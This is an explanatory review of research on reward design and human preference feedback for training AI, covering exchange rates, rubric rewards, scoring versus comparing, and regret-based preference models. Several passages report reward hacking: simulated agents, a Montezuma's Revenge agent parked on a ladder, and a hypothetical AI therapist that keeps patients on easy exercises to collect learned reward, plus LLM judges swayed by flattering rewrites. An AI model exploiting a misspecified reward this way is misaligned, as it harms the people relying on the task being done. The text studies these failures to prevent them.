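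An agent starts in an ordinary state worth 0. To reach a goal worth 20, it must pass through a halfway state worth −1, and after reaching the goal it returns to the start. If it takes 100 steps on average to get from the start to the halfway state, a full round takes 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. If the designer instead gives the halfway state +1 because it leads to the goal, completing rounds earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the halfway state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its average under the true rewards is −1 per step, the worst possible.

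Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as mixing some of a state's value into its reward. They prove that mixing in any fixed share of value, however small, leads to this worst result if the goal is valuable enough and the route to the halfway state is slow enough.

### The price of a death

Even if designers avoid rewarding means, they must decide how much one outcome is worth in terms of another. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) had to do this in work on cancer trials, where they used reinforcement learning to choose monthly chemotherapy doses for simulated patients over six months. A higher dose shrank the tumour but made the patient sicker. The reward was −60 if the patient died and +15 if the tumour disappeared. Marked changes in tumour size or in the patient's general health added or subtracted 5 points.

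They explain that the penalty for death is high because survival is the main outcome in most large late-stage trials. That justifies a large penalty, but not 60 in particular. With these numbers, one death cancels out four cures. If only the current month counts, a dose that markedly shrinks the tumour scores higher on average than one that changes nothing, as long as its risk of killing the patient is below 5/65, or one in 13. A doctor might well reject that trade while agreeing with every item on the list. An infinite penalty wouldn't help, because every treatment carries some risk of death, so they would all score the same.

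*Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) calls the −60 a "striking though telling example" of a largely arbitrary reward. It also gives a milder example from robot football, where a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but nobody can easily say by how much.

Naming the goods can be difficult too. Designers leave things out, and Knox and colleagues struggle to define "passenger experience". But a designer who notices that the car brakes too hard can add comfort to the list. The designer must then decide how much comfort is worth a minute's delay, and each new item needs an exchange rate with all the others. People often give inconsistent answers when asked for these rates directly, though they may be able to give a bound, such as "a death is at least 1,000 times as bad as a month of nausea".

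Some exchange rates already exist. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which would price a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. This is useful for collisions, but there is no official price for a passenger's fright. A fixed price can also misrepresent what people want. If a car earns the same reward for every kilometre of progress, stopping halfway on every trip earns as much as completing half of all trips and cancelling the rest, even though most passengers would prefer the cancellations.

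### Written criteria and models that score them

Developers can now write criteria for a language model's responses in words and have another model score the responses. A list of criteria for one task is called a rubric. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a weighted rubric for each prompt before training starts. A second model judges whether a response meets each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and the rubric score is the weighted average.

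Suppose a rubric for the email to the client gives a weight of 3 to stating the problem clearly and 2 to being tactful. A clear but blunt email scores 3/5 = 0.6, and a tactful but vague one scores 0.4. If the weights are swapped, the vague email scores higher.

The method adds two more scores. Short programs check exact requirements such as a word limit, and the scoring model rates the response as a whole from 0 to 10, which the method rescales to between 0 and 1. If s_r, s_c and s_g are the rubric, program and overall scores, the reward is

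R = (s_r + s_c + αs_g) / (2 + α)

where α sets the weight of the overall score. If the prompt has no requirements that a program can check, s_c drops out and the divisor is 1 + α. At α = 1, breaking a lone word limit costs a third of the maximum reward, exactly as much as failing every criterion in the rubric. That exchange rate comes from the formula, and it changes during training because Weng and colleagues gradually reduce α.

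The method scored 85.1 on RewardBench v2, a test of how well reward models pick out the better responses, compared with 80.0 for the same scoring model on its own. Four language models trained with the reward improved by 4.7 to 8.7 points on average across five benchmarks. However, language models also grade three of those benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect preferences that the graders share with the scoring model.

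Other developers write a general principle instead of a rubric for each prompt. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a reward model to read a principle, such as a preference for concise language without jargon, and to score and rank responses by it. The same model can favour short answers for customer service and detailed ones for research, without retraining. To test this, they had four language models rank responses under 50 principles and combined the results. Two people then checked each combined ranking and agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect agreement). The checkers only accepted or rejected the models' rankings, so the test gives limited evidence about how people would make the trade-offs themselves.

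With written criteria, each response gets a single score with a fixed maximum, so a model can't keep raising its score by repeating a good sentence, the way the dog earned more by repeating good steps. But the criteria still need exchange rates, and models now set many of them. In Weng and colleagues' method, one model sets the weights in the rubric and another makes the remaining trade-offs in its overall score. A developer can read and change the weights, but the overall score doesn't show how the second model made its trade-offs. Even a principle such as "put accuracy before brevity" leaves it to the scoring model to set how many extra paragraphs a small correction is worth.

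Knox and colleagues suggest also using their sanity checks on learned reward functions. For example, a developer could pad an accurate answer until the scoring model scores a shorter, slightly less accurate one higher, then find out whether users would start to prefer the shorter answer at the same point.

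## Are people more reliable when they compare than when they score?

Developers who can't write down exchange rates in advance can instead ask people to score examples or compare them. People usually agree with each other more when they compare, but in some tasks the difference is tiny, and comparing can take much longer. A comparison also leaves out how much better the preferred example is, which may matter more than the extra agreement.

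### Why scores drift

A scale from 1 to 5 leaves each person to decide how good a 3 is. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to score works on this scale. The experts first studied reference paintings for each level and could look back at them at any time. Even so, the strictest expert gave an average of 2.30 and the most generous 3.65. One expert used the extreme scores, 1 and 5, only 10% of the time, and another used them 81% of the time. (The experts worked on three different sets of paintings, but each set mixed good, medium and poor work.)

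Differences in how generously people score can reverse a ranking. Suppose a generous expert would give painting A a 4 and painting B a 5, while a strict one would give them 2 and 3. Both think B is better. But if the generous expert scores only A and the strict one scores only B, A gets 4 and B gets 3. Subtracting each expert's average from their scores helps, as long as the experts have seen a similar mix of paintings.

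The same person's standard also changes. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors in machine translations. When two translations of a sentence contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it consistently only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When they saw the translations side by side, these figures rose to 68% and 79%. Some of that increase may come from translators copying a mark from one side to the other. But consistency also rose, to 47% and 64%, between translations they hadn't seen together, so working with pairs may have made their standards more consistent.

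The order of items can also affect their scores. Someone who gives an early item the top score can't score a better one higher, and a run of poor items can make an average one look good. For example, the people training the virtual dogs scored the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before.

A comparison gives people context, because the other option is always in view, but they can still be biased towards one position. Each of the painting experts chose the painting labelled A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time, which would suggest a position bias if the labels were assigned at random.

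### Thurstone's law

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to build a scale from comparisons in 1927, in his law of comparative judgment. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone sees it. The impressions form a bell curve around the item's position on the scale, μ, with a spread of σ, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the two impressions vary independently, the chance of picking i over j is

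P(i ≻ j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two essays are one unit apart and both spreads are 1, the better essay wins 76% of the time. If they are two units apart, it wins 92% of the time. A researcher can work backwards from the winning rates to the positions, without anyone having to state a number. The Bradley–Terry formula does the same job with a slightly different curve. A judge's general strictness drops out, because it shifts both impressions equally.

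Comparing isn't necessarily more accurate than scoring. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) points out that a score on a fine scale can take 100 values, while a comparison gives one bit of information. Comparing is worthwhile only if comparisons are sufficiently less noisy than scores, which they often were in experiments on a variety of tasks. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, under Thurstone's model, comparisons give a smaller worst-case error than the same number of scores once the noise in scores exceeds the noise in comparisons by a large enough factor. With enough judgements, that factor doesn't depend on the number of items or judgements.

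### Human judges in both formats

The painting study is the most thorough direct test. Each group of five experts judged 50 paintings in its own specialty (flowers and birds, landscapes or figures) on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The experts first scored every painting on all five criteria, giving 3,750 scores in total. After two days' rest, each expert compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on the same criteria, with ties allowed, giving 45,900 judgements in total.

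| | Comparing | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement of each expert's ranking with the group consensus | 0.787 | 0.694 |
| Pairs on which all five experts gave the same verdict | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Agreement on each pair, corrected for chance (kappa) | 0.373 | 0.306 |

For the last two rows, Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. Comparing did better than scoring in all three rows, and its advantage tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. The experts' comparisons were also rarely circular. For each expert, at most 4.5% of the sets of three paintings had A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

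Some of the advantage may come from the coarse scoring scale. With 50 paintings and only five possible scores, at least 225 of the 1,225 pairs must tie. Some may also come from familiarity, because the experts had seen every painting before they started comparing.

Comparing took about 108 of the 115 hours. Each judgement took a similar time in both formats, but there were many more pairs than paintings. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and produced a ranking that correlated 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts could score the same paintings in about an hour and a half in total, and their combined ranking correlated 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. The two correlations are with different rankings, and three experts contribute more to a five-person ranking than one does. Still, a developer with a small budget might do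 better to hire more scorers than to switch to comparisons. Fewer comparisons might also have been enough, because in a trial with a language model as the judge, the ranking settled well before 612 pairs.

Song and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for simply picking the better translation. The same three translators judged each translation in three ways. The table gives their agreement about which translation was better, again corrected for chance.

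| | Marking errors in one translation at a time | Marking errors in two side by side | Choosing the better of two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

For English to German, choosing the better translation was hardly more reliable than marking errors in each translation separately, though it cost about a third less. Reliability improved much more when people marked errors with both translations in view. Song and colleagues suggest that people who only choose a winner have to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities in their heads, and that they do so differently. A developer might therefore gain more from showing two responses together and asking for details than from asking only which is better.

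People can seem more reliable at comparing than they are if the pairs are easy to judge. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions described images, with ten questions in each format. They agreed on 95% of comparisons between different images, but the two captions in a pair differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale. When both captions described the same image and the average difference was only 1.16 points, agreement fell to 90%. Comparing was only slightly faster than scoring, at 9.5 seconds per question versus 10.2, though Minni and colleagues also cite a study of paintings in which comparing cut the time per judgement by 60%.

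Comparing doesn't remove real differences in taste. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 18,750 scores and 12,500 comparisons of responses to open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". Twenty-five people judged each item, and they often disagreed strongly in both formats. In such cases, low agreement doesn't mean that the judges were careless. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, therefore propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves rather than with an expert. When the painting experts judged some pairs twice, they gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time.

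### When scores and comparisons conflict

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score a language model's responses from 1 to 7, and separately asked people which of two responses was better. The scores and choices conflicted on 59.4% of 500 pairs.

Most of those conflicts involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats produced opposite winners in 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. People also often disagreed with each other when using the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule gives about 63% agreement between scores and comparisons, so changing the format made roughly as much difference as changing the person.

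The feedback format can still affect which model looks best. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, score and compare responses, then trained one reward model on the scores and another on the comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and people judged the picks against a stronger model's responses. When people judged by comparing, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. A developer who tests a system with the same kind of question used in training may overestimate how much it has improved.

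### Model judges

The findings about people don't carry over neatly to language models used as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four openly available models on pairs of chatbot responses. They rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, then had the models judge the pair again. The models changed their preference about 35% of the time when they compared the two responses, but 9% of the time when they scored each response separately.

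In a second test, every response followed its formatting instructions perfectly, so the right answer was always a tie. The models gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, even though ties were allowed. Comparing responses side by side seems to make these models choose a winner based on any difference, even an irrelevant one. A model that gave every response the same score would also be unaffected by irrelevant differences, but Tripathi and colleagues conclude that the scores reflected quality better too. They didn't test people, so it is unclear whether irrelevant differences also affect human judges more when they compare than when they score.

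For robot videos, the evidence favours comparisons. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had a model score and compare videos of robots attempting tasks, and answers to questions about the videos. In 20.15% of the training pairs, the option that lost the comparison had the higher score. The comparisons matched human experts' rankings better than the scores did, so they changed the scores as little as possible to fit the comparisons. For example, if a video with a score of 3 lost to one with a score of 2, they changed both scores to 2.5, then rounded them up to 3.

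### What a comparison leaves out

Because comparisons give only relative scores, Zhao and colleagues chose a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on and used them as fixed points. These tied the order from the comparisons to the 1–5 scale. Two ways of turning comparisons into scores then differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points.

It is harder to recover how much each improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that if a training method learns only which response to each prompt is better, it can't always find the best available model. Suppose a developer can choose between two assistants that differ on only two prompts. Assistant A writes a more tactful email to a client, and assistant B writes a crisper summary of a report. Two firms care about these improvements by different amounts:

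| | Value of the tactful email | Value of the crisp summary | Better assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 | 10 | 1 | A, by 9 |
| Firm 2 | 1 | 4 | B, by 3 |

The argument then takes four steps:

1. Both firms say that A's email is better than B's.
2. Both firms say that B's summary is better than A's.
3. The two sets of comparisons are identical, so any method that sees only the comparisons must treat the firms alike.
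4. If it picks A, it fails firm 2. If it picks B, it fails firm 1.

More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the firms would keep giving the same answers. The problem disappears if the developer can train a third assistant with A's tact and B's crispness, but training often involves trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples while training a model on comparisons. The model improved overall but finished worse than it started on 27% of the examples.

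The Bradley–Terry formula treats a more one-sided vote as a larger difference in quality. But nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake, just as they prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the votes look the same even though the second improvement matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one vote for each pair, which can't show how one-sided opinion is on that pair.

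The proof covers comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and other comparisons can reveal more. A developer could ask each firm which assistant it prefers overall, but judging a whole model might take weeks. The developer could instead ask each firm to choose between a crisp summary for certain and a 20% chance of a tactful email. Firm 1 would take the gamble, because it values the gamble at 2 and the summary at 1. Firm 2 values the summary at 4 and the gamble at 0.2, so it would take the summary.

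### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's own remedy is to ask for willingness to pay. The evaluator picks the better response and then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If w is that price, the reward model r learns to match the gap in scores to the price, by minimising the sum of

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

If the model starts with equal scores for both responses, a $10 improvement contributes 100 to this sum and a $1 improvement contributes 1. In ordinary training on comparisons, each would contribute 0.69. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, maximising the average of these rewards finds the best available model. They assume that the prices are accurate and that each extra dollar is worth the same to the evaluator.

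Five labellers made more than 25,000 of these judgements, on prompts from two public sets of chatbot conversations. They said that choosing a response and adding a price took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. The prices often made sense. For example, one labeller put a high price on replacing a response that consisted only of a spreadsheet error, and a very low one on choosing between two adequate explanations of "nuclear family".

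In the most direct test, two models differed on just three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83%. The same labellers supplied the prices and the overall preferences, so the result mainly shows that their answers were consistent.

A test with ordinary chatbot training was less convincing. On new pairs, the model trained on prices favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time and the model trained on choices 51.1%, both close to chance. Weighting each pair by its price raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on prices did better on differences of substance and worse on differences of style, as intended. But its unweighted result ranged from 34% to 65% depending on one training setting, so small differences are hard to interpret.

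### Wealth and unreliable prices

The prices people give depend on what they can afford. Suppose a wealthy labeller would pay $20 to remove a clumsy phrase and $200 to correct a wrong dose of medicine, while a poorer one would pay $1 and $10. If the developer uses the dollar amounts directly, the wealthy labeller's price for the clumsy phrase counts twice as much as the poorer labeller's price for the wrong dose. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's prices by their standard deviation, which makes these two labellers count equally.

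Rescaling doesn't help if someone can't afford to state their full price. Suppose the wrong dose is 1,000 times as bad as the clumsy phrase, but the poorer labeller has only $50 to spare. They might price the phrase at $1 and the dose at $50, and dividing both by the same number leaves the ratio at 50 instead of 1,000. Rescaling can also erase real differences in how much people care. A labeller who offers pennies because no improvement matters much to them gets the same overall weight as one who depends on the answers.

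Whitfill and Slocum's proof avoids these problems because it concerns the preferences of a single developer. In practice, a developer could give every labeller the same budget of points to spend on the developer's behalf. For part of the dataset, labellers used a scale without money, on which one reference improvement had a value of 1.

The labellers also never paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which hypothetical and real payments were broadly similar. Exaggerating every price by the same factor does no harm, because it only changes the unit. The prices don't have to be exact either. In the example of the two firms, firm 1 would have to misjudge the ratio between its prices by a factor of ten before the developer picked the wrong assistant.

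A more serious problem is that stated prices often barely rise with the size of the benefit, which economists call scope insensitivity. Suppose firm 1's labellers price a tactful email at $5 and a crisp summary at $4, when the true values are 10 and 1. If one assistant is better on one email and the other is better on two summaries, the true totals are 10 and 2, but the stated totals are $5 and $8, so the developer picks the wrong assistant. Counting wins would lead to the same mistake, because the second assistant wins two prompts to one. If a person states the same price for everything, the prices add nothing to the comparisons.

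Erratic prices can do more damage than flat ones because the training method squares its errors, so one careless answer of $1,000 can outweigh thousands of sensible answers of $10. The labellers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small shared set, so a developer who uses prices should probably cap them and ask some questions twice.

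## What are people judging when they compare two pieces of behaviour?

A clip of behaviour usually ends before the task is finished. A person who watches a robot for a few seconds may judge what has happened so far, where the robot seems to be heading, or whether it chose well. The person may answer "this clip is better" in each case, but an AI should learn different things from that answer depending on what the person judged.

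*SP3O* (2026) points out that most training methods assume people judge only what happened in the clip, and it proposes an alternative. The evidence suggests that people also take the future into account. This can do surprisingly little harm, or it can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

### Partial return, regret and luck

Suppose a robot is 5 steps from its goal and each step gives a reward of -1. In clip A it walks 3 steps away from the goal, and in clip B it walks 3 steps closer.

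The partial-return model assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(B ≻ A) = σ(Σr_B − Σr_A), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Both clips have a return of −3, so the model predicts a coin flip.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the clip that departs least from the best possible behaviour. They measure the departure by regret:

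regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps in the clip, and the stars mean that the AI behaves as well as possible afterwards. Each term is the amount that one action loses compared with the best action available. If every action has a predictable result, the values of the states in the middle cancel out:

regret = V\*(start) − (Σr + V\*(end))

Clip A: −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6

Clip B: −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0

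The regret model therefore predicts that people choose B with probability σ(6 − 0), or about 99.8%.

The models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit the wall yet, but the second has the lower regret.

A third model, change in expected return, uses (Σr + V\*(end)) − V\*(start). In a predictable world, this is regret with the sign reversed. The two differ when luck matters, because change in expected return includes what actually happened, while regret measures only the quality of the decision. To see the difference in the blunt email example, suppose each clip lasts one step, so the viewer can see whether the client is offended but the client hasn't left yet.

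| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send now, client not offended | +1 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| Send now, client offended | +1 | −9.5 | 2.5 |
| Ask first | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If people judge by partial return, sending looks better than asking even when the client is about to leave. If they judge by change in expected return, sending looks better only when the assistant got lucky, and if they judge by regret, asking always looks better.

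### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret in a game with a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either ended the game. Moves cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, coins added $1 and roadblocks cost $1. People learned these rules, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

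Because everyone had learned the same rewards, the researchers could calculate both statistics for every clip and check which predicted the answers better. They used the average of −log P, which training a reward model also minimises, so lower is better. A coin flip scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. The partial-return model therefore gave a typical answer a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Regret did better, but it still left much of what people chose unexplained. That isn't surprising, since the researchers had designed the game to make the best route hard to see.

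A second test supports the idea that people look ahead. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs large enough to test. But the van always went where the driver steered it, so the study can't show whether people were judging decisions or results.

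The researchers also fitted reward functions to the answers, without giving the algorithm the true rewards. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With fewer, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model. The researchers had collected a second batch of clips solely to improve the partial-return model, and without that batch it led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

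The missing information was whether the van should arrive at all. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes a penalty of 1 into a reward of 1, so the van should now drive around forever. But the partial return of every three-step clip rises by 6, so the predicted choices don't change. Clips in which the van arrives early can reveal the difference between the original and changed rewards. Regret doesn't have this problem, because changing the rewards in this way also changes which routes are best.

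Luck causes a similar problem. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10, and the safe option returns 0. An evaluator who judges by partial return and never makes mistakes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. An evaluator who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it lost, and the safe option when the prize is 9.

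Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always reveal which policies are best, while comparisons based on partial return sometimes don't. This makes regret an attractive basis for people's judgements, but they also need to know more to use it. We can learn more from each answer under the regret model because the model assumes that the evaluator can already recognise the best action.

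### Whose future do people imagine?

The regret model assumes that people picture the AI behaving perfectly after the clip ends. A short road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver and a terrible one for a clumsy driver, so an evaluator's judgement of the route should depend on how skilled they think the driver is.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with videos from a driving simulator. Some people first saw the car drive well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no introductory video. They all then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. All the driving in these clips was legal. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group, using only the answers that people were extremely confident about.

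People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

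Evaluators' wrong beliefs about an AI can make training worse. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues used comparisons from simulated evaluators to train agents that acted randomly at different rates. For an agent that never acted randomly, the average return was 7.92 when the evaluator knew this and 3.47 when the evaluator expected random actions half the time. For an agent that did act randomly half the time, the average return was −7.36 when the evaluator knew this and −8.45 when the evaluator believed it never acted randomly. But when the agent acted randomly 10% of the time, training worked better if the evaluator believed it never did than if the evaluator knew the true rate.

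Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people judge a half-finished solution by imagining how it will continue and what the model could have written instead. Their training method compares the value under the best policy with the Q-value of the policy that wrote the text. It improved results on mathematical reasoning and human-preference benchmarks, which is evidence that the method is useful, but annotators could be judging in some other way.

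People can be wrong about the world as well as about the AI. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. In clip A the robot goes to the left edge of a grid, and in clip B it moves towards the treasure on the right. Someone who wrongly believes that the left edge wraps round to the right edge will prefer A. An AI that uses the regret model, knows the true layout and assumes that the person does too will infer that the person wants it to be at the left edge.

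Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring clips by bootstrapped return instead:

Σr + V(end)

Here V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The algorithm learns r and V separately, so the person's mistake about the grid goes into V, and the AI can pursue r using its own, better knowledge of the layout. Marklund and Van Roy prove that r captures what the person wants if the person judges clips by the futures they imagine and thinks that a clip has no permanent effect on how often the AI visits each state.

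The model also recovers suitable rewards if people ignore the future, because V can be zero. But a partial-return model generally learns the wrong rewards from people who look ahead. The drawback of the more flexible model is that the algorithm has to learn two functions from the same comparisons.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Suppose people judge by regret but a developer assumes they judge by partial return. The developer then fits a number to each step so that the sums predict people's choices. For the robot, 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away would work, because clip A then totals −6 and clip B totals 0. These numbers are optimal advantages, meaning they compare each action with the best one available. A step away gets −2 because it wastes one step and takes another to undo. Unlike the live feedback for the virtual dogs, these numbers don't depend on how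 well the learner has been doing.

The developer calls these numbers rewards and trains the robot to maximise their sum. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is harmless if the numbers are exactly right. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the robot gets the highest sum by taking the best action at each step, whatever the discount factor. In simulations, an ordinary learning algorithm learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards, because every step showed immediately whether the action was right.

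Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine where zero is. Adding 1.5 to every number gives +1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away, and it predicts the same choices. But the robot now gains 1 every time it steps away and back, so it never arrives. This is the same kind of positive cycle as the virtual dog's, even though nobody rewarded individual steps. If the error goes the other way and every loop loses points, the robot will try to end the task, which is fine for a delivery but not for a task that should continue.

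In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues found that the sign of the best loop's total was a good predictor of whether this mistake would hurt performance. They suggest treating a finished task as if it continued forever with a reward of 0, and including some of those extra steps in the clips. This moved the best score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way, and greatly improved the results. A simpler remedy is to take the action with the highest learned number in each state and ignore the numbers for later steps. An error that is the same for every action in a state then doesn't affect the choice, but this remedy is right only if people judged by regret.

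This may explain why ordinary RLHF works well for chatbots despite its doubtful assumption about people. Knox and colleagues point out in their follow-up that developers often train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next response and ignore the rest of the conversation, which means setting γ to 0. That is an odd choice for a conversation with many turns if the scores are rewards, but it is correct if they are advantages, because advantages already take later turns into account. The algorithm is the same under both interpretations, so its success doesn't show which one is true. The difference would matter if a developer added up the scores over a whole conversation, because a constant error in them would then reward or punish the chatbot for every extra turn.

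### Mistaking value for reward

Value is a much more dangerous thing to mistake for reward. In the example from Marklund and colleagues of a halfway state worth −1 on the way to a goal worth 20, a designer's small reward for the halfway state was enough to trap the agent there. Standard reward learning can cause the same failure without any such decision by a designer:

1. People compare pairs of single steps that begin in the same state.
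2. They judge by bootstrapped return, with accurate estimates, so they tend to choose the step that leads to the state with the higher value.
3. The algorithm assumes partial return, and its reward function can score only states. It therefore explains the choices by giving each state a reward equal to its value, plus a constant.
4. The agent maximises its average learned reward.

In this example, the halfway state and the goal have values about 18.6 and 19.8 higher than the starting state's. If the starting state scores 0, staying halfway earns 18.6 per step, while a full round of 102 steps averages (18.6 + 19.8) / 102 ≈ 0.38 per step. The agent therefore stays halfway again. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, this happens whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01.

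Scoring the agent by advantages would have prevented it from staying halfway. Staying there uses up a step and brings the agent no closer to the goal, so the advantage of staying is about −1.2. A reward function that scores only states can't subtract the value of the state the agent was already in, so it rewards the agent for being somewhere promising, however long it has been there.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

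- The agent can't often visit the states with high rewards.
- The agent can often visit some states that have high value but much lower rewards than average.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. It could complete the level only once, but it could keep collecting the learned reward for as long as it stayed on the top rung.

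Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer. If the AI learns its reward from comparisons of therapy transcripts, it may learn to value the short exercises themselves. Since a cured patient leaves, the AI could get more reward by repeating easy exercises forever than by curing the patient. A company would probably notice and fix this, but the AI might then pursue some other intermediate step instead.

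The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward functions to mix reward and value less neatly. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone, which can still cause the failure. An AI that deliberately maximises people's approval of its next action avoids this failure because it doesn't add up future approval.

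### Teaching people to fit the model

A developer can try to get people to compare clips the way the preference model assumes, rather than change the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in versions of the delivery game. They showed some people the partial return or regret of each clip, without telling them to use it. They trained others to calculate one of the two and gave them practice with feedback. For a third set of people, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

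The table gives the percentage of answers that matched what an error-free version of the intended model would choose.

| Method | Intended model | Control group | With the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
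| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, regret matched people's answers better than partial return did, which supports the earlier study. Regret therefore had less room for improvement. Showing people the numbers had a large effect, but a developer who could calculate them would already know the rewards and wouldn't need the comparisons. Training people is more practical. The effect of training carried over to a new game for partial return but not for regret, possibly because calculating regret is tiring. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and were less confident that they could calculate regret.

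The groups in the experiment that showed people the numbers had about 40 people each, but the other groups had only nine or ten. The significance tests compared individual answers, so they may make the results look more certain than such small groups justify. The researchers also excluded many people for poor understanding or attention, and excluded more from some groups than others. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from the control group, nine of 19 from the partial-return group and one of 11 from the regret group.

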